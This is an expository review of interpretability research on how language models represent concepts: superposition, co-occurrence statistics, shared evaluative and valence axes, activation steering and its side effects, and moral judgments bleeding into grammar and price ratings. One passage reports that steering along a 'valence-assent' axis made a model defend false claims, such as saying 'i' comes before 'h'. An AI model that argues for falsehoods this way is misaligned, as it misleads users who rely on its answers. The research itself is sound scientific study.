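Only a₁ comes from feature 1. If feature 2 has a strength of 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with feature 1, it adds 0.3 to the reading even when feature 1 is absent.

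*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied how very small networks represent more features than they have dimensions, mostly using features that were unrelated and rarely active. The networks arranged the feature directions in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons, which keep interference between features low. They removed the remaining interference with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If language models worked only like this, two concepts could have aligned directions just because the model had too few dimensions to keep them separate, and the cosine between the directions would be little evidence of how the concepts are related.

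### Interference that helps

Interference between related features, which are common in real text, can be useful. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appear together and a network has one dimension for both. It can give both words the same vector, of length 1/√2, so that their inner product is 1/2. When both words are present, each contributes 1/2 to the reading for "Christmas", giving the correct value of 1. If "December" appeared alone, "Christmas" would still get a reading of 1/2, a false signal that a ReLU with a suitable threshold could remove.

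Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested this idea on Wikipedia text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words each passage contains, ignoring order and repetition. They then trained a network to compress this record into a few hundred numbers and reconstruct it. Because the features are the words themselves, the researchers knew exactly what the network had to represent.

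The network placed words that occur in the same passages close together. The months formed a circle, and "Christmas" pointed in the same direction as the winter months. Interference from related words helped the network reconstruct "Beatles". Given a list containing only that word, the network could hardly reconstruct it. In real passages, the network's reconstruction accounted for more than half the variance in whether "Beatles" was present, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it.

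Related words cluster more strongly when the network has to compress more. The clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned at 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Giving every feature a separate, nearly unit-length direction requires a total squared weight roughly equal to the number of features. Using only the correlations requires a total roughly equal to the number of dimensions, which is much smaller, so weight decay penalizes the tightly clustered solution less.

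A single network can arrange different words in different ways. In a network with 800 numbers, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU. Stevinson and colleagues call it an open question whether networks in general mainly suppress interference or use it.

Prieto and colleagues also show that similar geometry can arise without any correlations. They trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, such as north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any other two. The task itself required a map, and the network still learned the cities' coordinates. A linear probe could even place cities it had not been trained on. Keeping only the directions for the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. *Structure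 Before Collapse* (2026) studies when next-token prediction gives related words related vectors without co-occurrence driving it.

### Frequency and linear structure in full-size models

The networks above are much simpler than language models. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for effects of co-occurrence in language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each of 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, they approximated the model's computation with a single linear map. The map for capitals, for example, takes the hidden state for "France" to the one that produces "Paris". They then measured how often editing a hidden state with the map changed the model's answer as intended, for example from Paris to another capital.

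The linear map worked better when the two terms of a fact appeared together more often in the training data. The correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the first term alone and 0.59 for the second. In OLMo-7B, the maps worked almost perfectly once the paired terms in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. This threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, the maps worked this well whether a relation reached the threshold near the start or the end of training.

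These are correlations in three models, and frequent facts may be easier in other ways. Linear maps for facts also differ from directions for concepts like emotion. But the study suggests that frequency affects which concepts have clean linear representations. If a model was trained on little text about AI systems with feelings, for example, a direction computed from prompts about them may reflect what the model learned about people or about machines.

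### By-product of the corpus or part of meaning

Nava and Wyart write that this geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". On this view, directions for emotions and human partners could align because people write about feelings when they write about people, and the alignment would not show that the model attributes feelings to its partner.

On the opposing view, learning which words share contexts is a way of learning meaning. Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, and some philosophers and linguists hold that a word's use is at least part of its meaning. The circle of months partly supports this view. People mention December with January and skiing because of how the year works, so co-occurrence statistics contain information about the calendar.

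Words can appear in similar contexts without having similar meanings. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences but are opposites. Merullo and colleagues mention that language models associate pilots with men, though a pilot need not be a man. An alignment between directions for occupation and gender could therefore accurately reflect the training data but give a misleading picture of how the concepts are related.

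The by-product view explains where the geometry comes from more convincingly than it explains what the model does with it. A model can acquire a circle of months from word counts and then use it to compute which month comes five months after November. Whether a direction that began as a statistical pattern later counts as representing a concept depends partly on such uses, and theories of representational content differ on how much. For human partners and emotions, the relevant evidence is whether the model uses the same direction when it predicts what a person will do and when it answers someone it classifies as human.

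### Deep layers

Co-occurrence theories work best for vectors that belong to single words. They explain much less about hidden states in deeper layers, which depend on the whole preceding text. For example, the word vector for "May" is out of place among the months because "may" is also a verb. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, Gemma 2 2B's representations of the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues do not explain this effect.

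*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures how much each token attends to each other token on average over a large corpus. In models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, these averages predict how a token's average hidden state changes from layer to layer better than a predictor built from co-occurrence does. The averages correlate strongly with co-occurrence, which may be why co-occurrence seems to explain so much.

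Adler and colleagues also replaced the attention in Pythia models with its averages at different stages of training. Early in training, this did not affect how well the models predicted text. Later, once the models had learned to pick up patterns within a prompt, it made their predictions worse. Models seem to learn average statistics first and then build their use of context on them.

Context is especially important for Metzgar's partner direction. Her probes could decode the partner label but not the code word, although both used the same words. Counts of those words in the training data therefore cannot explain the difference, but they could still explain why the partner direction aligns with directions for emotions or social roles.

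OLMo would be a good model for testing this, because its training data is public and Merullo and colleagues have already built a tool for counting words in it. A researcher could count how often words for each mental capacity appear near words for people and near words for AI systems, then use the counts to predict which capacities align most with the partner direction. If the prediction held in early layers but failed in later ones, something the model does with context would have to explain the difference.

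## Broad axes that many concepts share

In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between two opposites, such as warm–cold and ugly–beautiful. They called this method the semantic differential. Ratings of hundreds of words on dozens of scales depended mostly on three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) reports that later researchers found the same three dimensions in many countries.

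If a language model has broad dimensions, two concepts can have aligned directions because both have a position on one of them. The model may well learn these dimensions from co-occurrence, but even then the alignments would have a common source, so we wouldn't need a separate explanation for each pair of concepts.

Research on emotion uses a closely related set of axes: valence (pleasant or unpleasant), dominance (powerful or submissive) and arousal (excited or calm). *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) relates them to Osgood's evaluation, potency and activity. The axes may not be equally universal. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compares directions for human ratings across languages and finds that the valence direction is largely the same, while the arousal direction differs more.

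### How scales correlate without being synonyms

People tend to rate soft things as kind, but a soft voice can be cruel. Two scales can correlate without having the same meaning if each combines a shared dimension with something specific to that scale.

Let e, s and t be perpendicular directions of length 1. The first is evaluation, the second is whatever is specific to beauty, and the third is whatever is specific to kindness. Suppose the directions for beautiful–ugly and kind–cruel are

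u = 0.8e + 0.6s

v = 0.8e + 0.6t

Both directions have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If words vary equally along e, s and t, their positions on the two scales also have a correlation of 0.64. The model can still represent a beautiful but cruel character, because s and t vary independently. Removing e from both directions leaves 0.6s and 0.6t, which are perpendicular.

A confound in the example sentences raises the cosine in the same way, but a researcher can remove it by choosing better examples. Evaluation is harder to remove because it is part of what the words mean; "kind", for example, describes one way of being good.

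Two concepts can also align with a third through broad axes without aligning with each other. If brave–cowardly is an equal mix of evaluation and potency, it has a cosine of 0.71 with both good–bad and strong–weak, even if those two are perpendicular. So a direction may align with ten others for several different reasons.

### Thirty-two axes in Llama and Qwen

Kozlowski and Boutyline compared hidden states with a recent survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population. The survey used 360 words and 20 scales from a 1958 study, and added 16 scales for more social attributes, such as free–unfree. An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. Kozlowski and Boutyline dropped four scales that were too similar to others, which left 32.

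The researchers got a vector for each word, such as "army", by running the model on four short prompts about it and averaging the hidden states. They used the same prompts to build an axis for each scale from ten antonym pairs, then projected all 360 words onto each axis. This is a form of semantic projection, which Gabriel Grand and colleagues applied to word embeddings in 2022. Grand's team showed, for example, that projecting animal names onto a line from "small" to "large" approximately recovers people's judgments of the animals' sizes.

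In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, the projections correlated with the human ratings on every scale. The weakest correlation was above 0.3 and the strongest above 0.8. The smaller model's projections matched the ratings slightly better. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

Kozlowski and Boutyline then compared the axes with one another. When people's ratings on two scales correlated, the model's axes for those scales tended to have high cosine similarity. They plot this match but don't quantify it.

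The 32 axes form 496 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. If evaluation is what the axes mainly share, the cosine of any pair is roughly the product of two numbers, one for how evaluative each axis is. The 496 cosines would then depend on only 32 numbers, and the match might mostly show that the better end of each scale is the same in the model as in the respondents' ratings. Removing evaluation from both the axes and the ratings, then comparing them again, would show how much of the match remains.

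### How much three components explain

Principal component analysis also measures how much the axes have in common. If all 32 axes were perpendicular, three components would account for 9.4% of the variance (3/32). The first three accounted for over 45% in the 3B model and over 33% in the 70B model. For the projections of the 360 words, the figure was above 70%, but that also depends on which words were chosen.

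Perpendicular axes are a low baseline because hidden states vary mostly within a small part of the space. If differences between hidden states were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the first three components of 32 random differences would account for about 20% of the variance. Both models are still above this level, but by less than they are above the 9.4% expected for perpendicular axes.

A large component is also compatible with quite separate axes. If every pair of the 32 axes had a cosine of c, the first component would account for

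(1 + 31c) / 32

For c = 0.3, the first component explains 32% of the variance, though any two axes are still 73 degrees apart. This share also depends on which scales the researcher includes. Adding more scales like good–bad would increase it without any change in the model. With only 32 axes, the analysis can't show how many dimensions the model uses for meaning in general.

The evidence for evaluation is stronger than for potency and activity. The first component corresponded closely to evaluation in both the survey and the models, but the second and third did not match well one by one. Kozlowski and Boutyline found a good match only with canonical correlation analysis, which searches for the combinations of components that agree best and so finds some agreement even in random data. With 32 scales and three components on each side, the squares of the three correlations would add up to about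 0.29 by chance. The reported correlations are high enough that they are probably not due to chance, but they don't show that the models have separate axes for potency and activity.

### Evaluation in the antonym pairs

The axes may partly reflect evaluation because of the antonym pairs used to build them. In many pairs of opposites, one word is more pleasant than the other, and averaging ten pairs does not remove a slant they all share. For example, a soft–hard axis built from pairs like gentle–harsh and tender–rough would partly be a good–bad axis.

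A crossed design could test whether the soft–hard axis aligns with kind–cruel only because the soft words in its pairs are more pleasant than the hard ones. The researcher would add pairs in which the hard word is more pleasant, such as flabby–firm and mushy–crisp, so that pleasantness cancels out in the average. If the axis still aligned with kind–cruel, pleasantness could not be the reason. The match with the survey doesn't settle the question, because people may also have been influenced by which end of a scale sounded nicer.

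Word length could cause a similar problem. Negative words often have a prefix, as "unfree" does, and may need more tokens, which would bring in the first-token artifact. This is probably not important here, since the last token alone gave consistent results.

### Human–machine and natural–artificial

Kozlowski and Boutyline dropped the human–machine scale, one of four they removed, because it was too close to natural–artificial. This suggests that a direction separating humans from AI may partly be a direction for natural versus artificial things. It could then align with any other concept that has a position on that axis, including concepts unrelated to minds.

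However, similar ratings don't prove that a model uses the same direction for both scales. A respondent asked whether a river is more like a human or a machine has no good answer and may consider whether it is natural instead. Among everyday words, most machines are artificial and all humans are natural, so the two properties are hard to separate, like the two properties of the 100 nouns. Kozlowski and Boutyline don't report a cosine for this pair of axes.

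A researcher could build a natural–artificial axis from pairs that involve neither people nor machines, such as wool and nylon or lake and reservoir, and compare it with Metzgar's partner direction. Naturalness alone is unlikely to explain all of her results, because her biological prompts also contrast natural with artificial things but aligned less with the partner direction than her mental prompts did.

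### The same axes before any context

In their 2025 study, Kozlowski and colleagues found much of this structure in input embeddings, before any layer has processed the text. They used Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, 28 of the survey's scales, and the 301 words that are single tokens in these models. The projections correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, a little lower than in the later study of hidden states.

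In the 12B model, the cosines between axes correlated at 0.76 with the survey's correlations between scales. The cosines were modest, with many below 0.05 and many others between 0.1 and 0.3. Three components accounted for 40–55% of the variance in the words' projections. The first was clearly evaluation and the third was roughly activity, but the second was closer to vibrancy than to potency, with blank–colorful and bland–savory as its main scales. Llama and Qwen embeddings showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

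Kozlowski and colleagues also whitened the embeddings, which makes them vary equally in every direction. This lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. They conclude that the cosines between the original embeddings reflect real relations between meanings, and that whitening removes those relations.

The example of beauty and kindness shows how this could happen. Suppose words vary three times as much along evaluation as along s or t. Whitening divides the evaluation part of each direction by three, so u becomes 0.27e + 0.6s and v becomes 0.27e + 0.6t. Their cosine falls from 0.64 to 0.16. A low cosine after whitening is not evidence against a shared axis, because whitening shrinks the broad dimensions that many concepts share.

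But whitening magnifies noise, which would also weaken the match with people, even if the original cosines were partly accidental. To separate the two effects, a researcher could remove only the evaluation axis, leave the rest of the space unchanged, and check whether the match falls by a similar amount.

### Valence and arousal

Studies of emotion give more evidence that one broad axis can organize many concepts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic computed directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it. To get the emotion's direction, they averaged the model's hidden states over those stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

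The first principal component accounted for 26% of the variance among the 171 directions and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older study of people, the first component correlated with human ratings of valence (r = 0.81) and the second with ratings of arousal (r = 0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising and expect even a simple embedding model might show similar structure.

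In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The first two components accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, close to the original figures. The correlation with valence was 0.72 and held across layers and different sets of emotions. The correlation with arousal was 0.67, but only in late layers and only when all 171 emotions were included, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

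Hollowell also confirmed part of what Sofroniew and colleagues expected. Input embeddings alone already gave a correlation of 0.48 for valence, but only 0.18 for arousal. The individual words of a story carry much of the information about whether an emotion is pleasant, but the model seems to need context to compute how intense it is.

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found the same difference with another method. They used labeled texts to compute directions for 27 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. They then looked for combinations of principal components that predicted the model's own ratings of each emotion's valence and arousal. These combinations form a valence-arousal subspace, a plane on which the emotions lie roughly in a circle.

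In Llama, positions along the two axes had correlations of 0.97 and 0.87 with the ratings used to fit them. As a harder test, Sun and colleagues projected 44,728 words onto the axes and compared their positions with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the low arousal correlation to the lack of context in single words, which agrees with Hollowell's result. Fitting an axis to 27 ratings may also have contributed.

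A valence axis also appears in many models, though its form varies. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one for each of 14 models from paraphrases of nine short stories about different emotions. The axes from six sizes of Qwen3 had an average correlation of 0.995, but the average between model families was 0.585. The method did not find a clear valence axis in three older small models.

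These studies are less informative about the link between emotions and human partners because they subtract the average over all emotions. This removes whatever the emotions have in common, including the difference between feeling something and feeling nothing. Metzgar's emotions dimension is closer to that difference. Valence and arousal describe how emotions differ from one another, so they can't show whether the model links having emotions to being human.

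### Off-target effects

If two directions have a common part, steering along one also moves a hidden state along the other. Adding α û to a hidden state changes its projection onto a second direction by

α (û · v̂) = α cos(u, v)

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses this change in the inner product to define the side effects of steering. If α is 0.33 times the length of the hidden state and the cosine is 0.64, the projection onto the second direction changes by 0.21 times that length. Steering should have an off-target effect if the model's judgments depend on the second projection. This effect should grow with the cosine and reverse if the cosine is negative.

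Kozlowski and Boutyline tested this by asking the model whether it associates a word, such as "piano", more with "soft" or "hard", and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. They then steered the hidden states of "piano" along a different axis, such as beautiful–ugly, and measured how much the probabilities changed. They steered only the hidden states of that word, so steering could not directly raise the probability of an answer.

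When a word was shifted along one axis, the cosine between that axis and another strongly predicted the direction and size of the effect on the other. For example, making "piano" more beautiful also made the model more likely to call it soft. In the 2025 study, Kozlowski and colleagues got a similar result by changing the word's input embedding. In the smallest Gemma model, the effect averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned axes. The study used both orders of the two answers, so a simple preference for the first one can't explain the effect.

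Off-target effects were much smaller in Llama 70B than in Llama 3B. The direct effects of steering, such as how far the beautiful–ugly axis changes judgments of beauty, were also smaller, by a factor of about ten. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore think the larger model is more resistant to steering, not that its concepts are more independent.

The smaller effects could also come from where they steered. They changed the 70B model at its middle layer, and the 3B model about 30% of the way through. By the middle layer, attention blocks may already have copied information about "piano" to later tokens, which the steering does not change. The 70B model may also be more certain of its answers, in which case the same change in odds would move its probabilities less. Doubling the odds moves a probability of 50% to 67%, but moves 1% only to about 2%. Kozlowski and Boutyline found this problem in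 the smallest Qwen model, where many effects looked close to zero until they measured them on a scale without these limits. Using such a scale and dividing each off-target effect by the direct effect would make the models easier to compare.

### Side effects that cosines do not predict

The cosine is a much worse predictor of how steering changes whole answers. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness and refusal, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered along differences in means while the models answered 96 prompts, and another model scored every answer from 1 to 4 for each of the 67 behaviors.

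Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs had a statistically significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20–0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points. But the cosine between two directions explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several modified versions explained 23%.

Side effects depend on which behavior the researcher steers. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two directions can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever behavior is steered.

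Ong and colleagues made better predictions by treating the two behaviors differently. They represented the steered behavior by its steering direction v, and the measured behavior by a probe r at a later layer. A matrix W, fitted on ordinary text, estimates how a change at the first layer affects the later one. The predicted side effect is

(W v) · r

Swapping the two behaviors changes both the steering direction and the probe, so the predicted sign can change. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

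The results still suggest some shared axis. A single pattern, from elaborate to terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the side effects of steering. Without steering, the main pattern accounted for only 8.6–10.0% of the variance in scores. Because the behaviors varied together much more under steering than they normally do, a shared response to steering is not good evidence that the model represents the behaviors as similar.

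The two results are compatible because the experiments measure different things. Kozlowski and Boutyline changed one word and measured a single judgment about it, which is close to the simple case where the projection determines the answer. Ong and colleagues changed every token of a long answer, in which each sentence affects the next.

Steering can also have side effects when the cosine is exactly zero. Sun and colleagues made their valence and arousal axes perpendicular, yet steering Llama toward positive valence raised the arousal of its text by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and steering toward negative valence raised it by 0.22 points. A linear effect would have raised arousal in one case and lowered it in the other. Sun and colleagues point out that people also rate very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more arousing than neutral language.

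Metzgar's experiment tests whether steering along the attention direction makes the model behave as if its partner were human, which is only one half of the relation. Steering along the partner direction could have a weaker effect on judgments about attention, or even the opposite effect.

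## When the model confuses concepts that share an axis

Two concepts can share an axis in a model without causing errors. People also tend to rate soft things as kind, so a model whose soft–hard and kind–cruel axes overlap may have learned an association that people have. The model makes a mistake when one concept affects its judgments of another in cases where people judge the two separately. Testing for such mistakes requires a crossed design and, ideally, human ratings of the same items.

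### Grammar ratings of immoral sentences

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) ran this kind of test on moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, and made four versions of each, from grammatically flawless to full of errors. One group of people rated how moral the actions were, and another rated the grammar, both on a scale from −10 to 10. The table gives the average ratings for four of the 68 sentences.

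| | Donating a kidney | Selling fake cancer medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | grammar 8.9, morality 9.1 | grammar 8.2, morality −8.1 |
| Three or four errors | grammar −7.0, morality 8.7 | grammar −7.5, morality −9.2 |

Across all the sentences, people's ratings of grammar and morality had a correlation of 0.05. When Qwen2.5 7B rated the same sentences on the same scales, the correlation was 0.46. The model gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77, although the sentence has no errors. A sentence about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water got 9.29. Cho and colleagues present both as perfectly grammatical, but the second is their version with one error ("saving" should be "savings"), so the model gave the sentence with the error the higher grammar score.

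In a test of economic value, the background of each action included a product. For example, the nurse at a kidney donation wears either a cheap Casio watch or a Patek Philippe. The model had to rate the product's value, which has nothing to do with the action. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings correlated 0.73 with the action's morality and only 0.30 with the logarithm of the product's retail price.

The price result shows that the model is wrong, but not that people would do better, because nobody asked people to rate the products. Many people could not price a Howard Miller wall clock either, and the story around it might influence their guesses.

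### Which models confuse them

The table shows how strongly the ratings of several models correlated with morality and with the property they were supposed to measure.

| Model | Grammar ratings: morality | Grammar ratings: people's grammar ratings | Price ratings: morality | Price ratings: retail price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
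| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The grammar effect nearly disappears in large closed models, whose weights are not public. Cho and colleagues describe it as mostly a problem of open models, but GPT-3.5, which is closed, has the strongest grammar effect of all the chat models, and the open models Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B have almost none (0.04 and 0.09). The number of parameters was essentially uncorrelated with either effect. For example, the grammar effect is only slightly weaker in Qwen2.5 72B than in Qwen2.5 7B (0.37 and 0.45).

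The confusion didn't decrease in models whose hidden states have more dimensions, and Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that superposition isn't the cause. The argument is indirect, because models with more dimensions may also represent more features, in which case the features would overlap just as much.

Poor knowledge of prices may partly explain the price effect. OLMo's ratings barely reflect retail prices and follow morality very closely, as if they were based on the tone of the sentence when the model lacked price information. But poor price knowledge doesn't always lead to this mistake, since GPT-4o mini's ratings have a correlation of only 0.48 with retail prices and none with morality.

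### Why the distortion runs one way

Morality distorted the models' judgments of grammar and price, but not the reverse. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings, 0.06 with their grammar ratings and 0.00 with retail prices. The other models showed the same pattern.

A shared axis can produce this asymmetry if hidden states vary more along one direction than along the other. Let m and g be directions of length 1 for morality and grammar, with a cosine of 0.2. Suppose a sentence's hidden state is 3x m + y g, where x is its morality and y is its grammar. If x and y are independent and vary equally, moral content moves the hidden state three times as far as grammar does. The projections are

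onto g: y + 0.6x

onto m: 3x + 0.2y

The grammar projection correlates with morality at 0.51, but the moral projection correlates with grammar at only 0.07. The two projections correlate with each other at 0.57, almost three times the cosine. A model that based its answers on these projections would make serious mistakes about grammar but hardly any about morality.

Hidden states in Qwen2.5 7B fit this account fairly well. Cho and colleagues computed a moral direction as the difference in means between 48 good and 48 bad actions, and a grammar direction from correct and incorrect sentences. They projected the 68 test sentences onto both directions. The correlation between the two sets of projections peaked at 0.75 in layer 21. At that layer, the moral projections did not depend reliably on grammar, but the grammar projections varied more with morality than with grammar.

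The results for price are harder to interpret. The price direction came from contrasts such as a racehorse and a rocking horse. Projections onto the price and moral directions had a correlation of 0.37 in layer 9 but −0.80 in layer 17, so immoral sentences projected as more expensive in the later layer. Yet in its final ratings, the model rated products in immoral sentences as cheaper. Cho and colleagues report that the price projections in layer 9 did not depend reliably on the actual price (p = 0.07). The projections come from the last token of each sentence, which may contain little information about a watch mentioned many words earlier.

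### Rare sentences and untuned models

Immoral and ungrammatical sentences could get low ratings for the same reason if both are rare in ordinary text. Cho and colleagues tested this with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity had a correlation of −0.15 with moral ratings and −0.59 with grammar ratings. If perplexity were the only link between moral and grammar ratings, their correlation would be about 0.15 × 0.59 = 0.09, far below the observed 0.46.

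The researchers also built a set of sentences whose perplexity was the same at every level of grammar, and the correlation between the ratings was still 0.40. In a further check, they adjusted for perplexity statistically and reported a correlation of 0.0491 with p < 0.001. The 0.0491 is probably a misprint, because a correlation that small can't be significant with 68 sentences, and the other figures imply a value near 0.47.

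The overlap seems to begin before developers train a model to act as an assistant. Base models are poor at using rating scales, so Cho and colleagues looked only at their hidden states. The moral projections correlated with both the grammar and price projections in the base versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B. Cho and colleagues suspect this happens because people use "good" for all kinds of value in the training text. If so, the models learned the alignment from co-occurrence, but the researchers have not tested this by changing the training data.

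Assistant training can change the overlap considerably. In one layer of Mistral Small, the correlation between moral and grammar projections differed by 1.07 between the base and assistant versions. A difference above 1 means the correlation was positive in one version and negative in the other.

### Flipping the moral component

To test whether the moral direction causes the mistakes, Cho and colleagues intervened on it while the model rated grammar and prices. Ordinary ablation did not reliably impair even the model's moral ratings, so they subtracted the component twice:

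h′ = h − 2 (h · v̂) v̂

They call this double ablation, but it flips the component instead of removing it. A hidden state with a projection of 3 onto the moral direction ends up with a projection of −3.

Flipping the moral component in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B improved its grammar ratings. Flipping it in the best layer also raised the correlation between price ratings and retail prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the sizes of animals, showed no consistent change. So the moral direction affects judgments of grammar and price, although choosing the best layer probably makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it is.

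However, the improvement doesn't show that the model's judgments are accurate once moral information is gone. Suppose the model's price rating is the true price plus twice the morality of the sentence. If all of the moral influence passes through the ablated component, removing that component leaves the true price. Flipping its sign instead gives the true price minus twice the morality, which is just as inaccurate as the original rating. If only half of the influence passes through the component, flipping its sign cancels the other half and leaves the true price.

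An improvement from flipping therefore suggests that the component carries only part of the moral influence. Flipping the component also lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings from 0.92 to only 0.68. If the model's ratings had depended on that component alone, the correlation would have become −0.92.

A similar experiment could show whether Metzgar's partner label causes mistakes. People generally expect more emotion from a human than from an AI, so an alignment between the partner and emotion directions is not necessarily an error. But people might rate the sadness of a message the same way regardless of who sent it. A researcher could give people and the model the same sad and cheerful messages, half labeled as from a human and half as from an AI, and check whether the label changes the model's ratings more than people's.

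### Good, true and agreeing

In October 2025, Lu and colleagues proposed a valence-assent axis, which suggests an even broader confusion, between what is good and what is true. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed each of 175 statements about values, such as that abortion should be legal. To find the axis, they used a subset with roughly equal numbers of supported and opposed statements. The first principal component of the hidden states in layer 28 accounted for 26.3% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decisions.

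Lu and colleagues then found one axis by asking whether words were positive or negative, and another by asking whether statements about alphabetical order were right or wrong. Projections onto the value axis correlated at 0.964 with projections onto the word axis and at 0.995 with projections onto the truth axis. The axes themselves were much less similar. Their entries correlated at only 0.56 and 0.64, which correspond to angles of about 56 and 50 degrees if treated as cosines.

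Steering along the value axis changed many kinds of judgment. It made the model more or less likely to call a news headline positive, and it could make the model defend false claims. For example, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h" to justify putting "ice" before "house" in alphabetical order. Steering affected judgments similarly in all eight models studied.

These results could also mean that the axis encodes agreement, or answering "yes", rather than a mixture of goodness and truth. A model that supports a policy, calls a headline positive and calls a statement right gives an affirmative answer each time. Lu and colleagues read the hidden states just before the model answered, so the axis could easily contain the answer, as in the steering vector for contradictions that Yuan and Vlachos computed.

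The answer format doesn't rule out this reading. "A" always meant support and "B" oppose, while "M" always meant a positive headline and "N" a negative one. The affirmative option also came first in every question. Lu and colleagues varied the order of the options only in a separate task, where the model chose between two words.

Some simple versions of the rival reading fail anyway:

- The axis is not just a direction for writing "A". Asking for a rating from 0 to 9 gave a similar axis (a correlation of 0.76), and the axis from the "A" and "B" answers also shifted choices between "M" and "N".
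- It is not a direction for choosing the first option. Steering moved the model toward the more positive word in pairs such as correct and incorrect, even though the order varied.
- It is not a general preference for one word over another, because steering had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as apple and banana.
- It does not depend on a fixed set of answers. When the model wrote open-ended arguments about controversial claims, steering moved both its reasoning and its conclusion from opposition to support.

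The results for word pairs are the best evidence that the axis contains more than agreement, since there was no claim to agree with. But "correct" and "positive" can also express agreement. The evidence would be stronger if the effect held for pairs like gain and loss, which are pleasant and unpleasant but don't answer a yes-or-no question.

Most of the results fit a broader direction that represents whether the model endorses whatever is under discussion. In seven of the eight models, the truth axis separated statements by the model's own answer better than by whether they were true. Gemma 2 9B was right about alphabetical order only 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its truth axis ranked every statement the model called "right" above every statement it called "wrong", but ranked a true statement above a false one only 71% of the time. If goodness and truth seem to share an axis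 because the model endorses good policies and true statements, it may not be confusing the two concepts.

Reversing the questions would help separate these readings. Survey researchers often do this because some people tend to agree with any statement. If the model had to say whether a statement is false, the answer for a true statement would be "no", so we could see whether the projection follows the statement's truth or the model's "yes". A crossed design could also test for confusion by checking whether the model is more likely to accept a pleasant falsehood than an equally plausible unpleasant one.

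### Pain and other unpleasant states

Concepts can share an axis and still be distinct in the model. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction specific to pain rather than unpleasantness in general. They used 200 sentences describing five kinds of pain, including physical pain, grief and humiliation, and five kinds of control: fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless bodily sensations and neutral facts. In 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, they subtracted the mean activation for the controls from the mean for the pain sentences, then removed from the result the main components along which the controls vary.

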